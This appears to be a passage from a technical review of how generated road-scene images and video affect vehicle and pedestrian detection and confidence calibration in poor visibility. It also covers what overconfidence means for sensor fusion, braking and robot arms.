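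NVIDIA's filter checks for vanished objects and other faults, and it discarded 3% of the videos. The filtering model's instructions include accepting minor imperfections but not comparing the video with the boxes, so it could fail to notice when a cyclist has a box but never appears in the video.

*FICGen* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of both kinds of error. Its generator, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, creates images of poor conditions with objects placed in given boxes. To check the results, the researchers ran an already trained detector on real photographs and on images generated from those photographs' boxes. The scores below are average precision out of 100, which rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

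| Conditions | Overlap between objects | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | Little | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Low light | Partial | 42.6 | 54.0 |
| Low light | Heavy | 28.7 | 32.1 |
| Bad weather | Little | 36.1 | 44.5 |
| Bad weather | Partial | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Bad weather | Heavy | 23.8 | 20.0 |

In low light, the detector found generated objects more easily than real ones at every level of overlap, possibly because the generator drew them too clearly. In bad weather, heavily overlapping objects were harder to find in the generated images than in the real ones. The generator may have merged or omitted some of them, as the researchers often saw earlier systems do. The scores can't confirm either explanation. The researchers also limited each image to 15 objects, so the generated scenes may have been less crowded than some of the photographs.

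A similar test used artificially blurred photographs. The detector scored 31.5 on these and 40.7 on generated versions of them, which suggests that the generator removed some of the blur. But the detector also scored higher on generated versions of clear photographs (54.2, compared with 48.3 on the originals), so most of the advantage does not come from removing blur.

Generated road scenes aren't always easier for detectors than real ones. *AutoAWG* reports that a detector scored lower on frames generated by editing driving video than on the original frames, although it scored lower still on frames from a rival generator.

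Small objects are also a problem because Stable Diffusion 1.5 shrinks each side of a picture eightfold before working on it, so a figure a dozen pixels tall spans only one and a half cells of the compressed grid. Wang and colleagues blame this kind of compression for the small vehicles missing from their aerial images. For distant pedestrians, a box with nothing recognisable in it may therefore be a bigger risk than an unnaturally clear figure.

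In *Domain-Compatible Synthetic Data Generation for Emergency Vehicle Detection*, Khullar, Sokhandan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of generated vehicles from that of generated surroundings. They argue that generated images usually lack the complexity of real road scenes, so they edited photographs instead. One set of images put generated ambulances, fire engines and police cars into real streets. The other kept the real vehicles and generated or altered the scene. The set with real vehicles improved emergency vehicle detection more for all five detectors they tried. This suggests that generated vehicles are a bigger weakness than generated streets, though the generated vehicles followed designs from many countries and the test photographs all came from Southern California.

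### Results in rain, fog and darkness

Ren and colleagues tested whether generated video helps a camera-based vehicle detector on real drives. They trained it on recorded clips alone, then on an equal mix of recorded and generated clips. Their score is a form of average precision that tolerates some error in the estimated distance, shown here out of 100:

| Real test scenes | 2,000 real clips | With generated clips | 20,000 real clips | With generated clips |
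|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.9 | 33.7 | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Rain | 28.0 | 32.3 | 43.2 | 46.8 |
| Fog | 26.5 | 30.8 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| Night | 28.5 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 47.8 |

The generated clips helped in every condition. With 2,000 real clips, the gain in rain and fog was only slightly larger than the overall gain, and with 20,000, the gain in fog was smaller than average. So much of the benefit may come from extra variety rather than from training on poor visibility. The scores cover only vehicles, so they don't show whether the detector got better at finding pedestrians or cyclists.

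For lane detection, Ren and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative to generated video, using image filters to imitate rain, fog and darkness on real photographs. In rain, the score rose from 45.8 without extra data to 48.3 with filters and 50.6 with generated video. The filters achieved about half of this improvement without generating any new content.

Wang and colleagues also trained detectors on their generated images and tested them on real photographs. On low-light photographs, a detector trained only on generated images scored 26.7, while one trained on the same number of real photographs scored 38.6. A detector trained on generated images first and then on real ones scored 40.6. In bad weather, adding generated images to the real ones raised the average score from 24.8 to 25.9. The score for motorcycles rose from 18.0 to 22.9, but the score for trucks fell from 23.4 to 20.5.

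These results suggest that mixing generated scenes with real ones doesn't generally harm perception in poor visibility. The low-light detector trained only on generated images, the closest match to a synthetic-trained model, did much worse. Earlier sections found similar losses with ordinary text-to-image generators, so layout conditioning doesn't fully prevent them.

None of these scores can show overconfidence. Average precision uses confidence only to rank detections, then measures how many are correct at each point down the list. If sharpening raised a detector's confidence in a vague shape from 0.60 to 0.95 without changing the order of its detections, the score would stay the same. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report calibration. Ren and colleagues also don't break down their results by occlusion or distance, although they saw in examples that generated lidar data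 helped a detector find more distant objects.

### Confidence in generated road scenes

Better detection doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel, trained on one kind of labelled image and used on another. Methods that greatly improved accuracy on the new images didn't improve calibration to the same degree. A developer who adds generated fog and sees a higher detection score should still check the detector's confidence separately.

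An earlier study did measure confidence on real roads. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) used 40 networks of the same pixel-labelling type, all trained on street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. They adapted Stable Diffusion to generate street scenes from Cityscapes label maps. These maps mark the visible outline of every object, so the generated scenes kept the occlusion of the real ones. They then prompted Stable Diffusion for fog, rain, snow, night and Indian streets.

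For each condition, they used the generated scenes to choose a temperature for each network, then measured ECE on real photographs of that condition. ECE fell for more than 90% of the networks in each of the four weather and night-time conditions, and for 72.5% on Indian streets. Choosing the temperatures with real photographs of the same conditions worked better.

The generated fog scenes must have been difficult enough to expose some of the networks' overconfidence. If the fog had been far too easy to see through, the networks would have looked well calibrated on it and the temperatures would hardly have changed. But the scenes may have been difficult for the wrong reasons, since unfamiliar textures can confuse a network as much as fog does.

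The result also comes from networks trained on photographs. It shows that generated scenes can help correct confidence after training, but not how training on such scenes affects confidence. ECE averages over all pixels, so large areas of road and sky can hide confidence errors on a distant person.

### When false certainty changes a decision

If a car would brake the same way for a cyclist and a pedestrian, a vision model's overconfidence about which one is ahead may not affect braking. Whether the model assigns 0.95 to "cyclist" and 0.05 to "pedestrian", or 0.60 and 0.40, the total probability of a road user is 1. Overconfidence matters more when the two classes move differently, or when the alternative is that nothing is there.

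Suppose the camera sees a dark patch that could be an obstacle or a shadow. It reports a probability of 0.95 for an obstacle, although the image warrants only 0.60. (Ideal guidance at γ = 7.5 would produce this error, but no study has shown it in a driving model.) The radar reports 0.30. If the two sensors' errors are independent and an obstacle was as likely as not beforehand, the car can combine the reports by multiplying their odds, where the odds are the probability of an obstacle divided by the probability of none:

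| Camera's report | Camera odds | Radar odds | Combined odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.43 | 8.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

A car that brakes hard when the model's probability is above 0.5 would brake in the first case but not in the second. Because the correct probability is 0.39, the car in the first case would be braking for a shadow about 61% of the time, and each needless stop puts the traffic behind it at risk.

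The same error can make a car miss a real hazard. Suppose the vision model gives a 95% probability that the patch is a shadow, when only 60% is warranted, and the radar gives a 70% probability of an obstacle. The combined probability of an obstacle is then 11% instead of 61%, so the car doesn't brake.

Whether the camera's error changes the car's decision depends on the braking threshold. If a missed obstacle is nine times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.1. It would then brake in all of these cases despite the error. Using a low threshold for slowing down gently and a higher one for braking hard would also limit the damage.

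When the camera is overconfident, the radar also has less influence on the combined result, so it protects least when the camera is confidently wrong. If the camera's probability is 0.95, the radar's must be below 0.05 to bring the combined probability under one half, but if the camera's is 0.60, anything below 0.40 is enough.

Combining successive frames can add to overconfidence even if the confidence for each frame is correct. Five consecutive pictures of the same vague shape contain little more information than one. If the car treated them as independent, it would combine five confidences of 0.60 into 0.88. A developer who finds overconfidence in a finished system should check this step before blaming the training images.

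### Robot arms

There seem to be no comparable results for robot arms, broken down by how much of an object the camera can see. Occlusion should matter at least as much for them, because the gripper often covers the object it is about to pick up. A layout could place objects on a table so that they hide one another, as it does on a street, but it would also have to include the gripper.

A robot arm usually has more time than a car and can move its camera for a better view. A second look would resolve many cases in which a box hides part of a mug, but only if the robot's confidence is low enough to trigger one. A robot that looks again whenever its confidence is below 0.8 will do so at 0.60 but not at 0.95.
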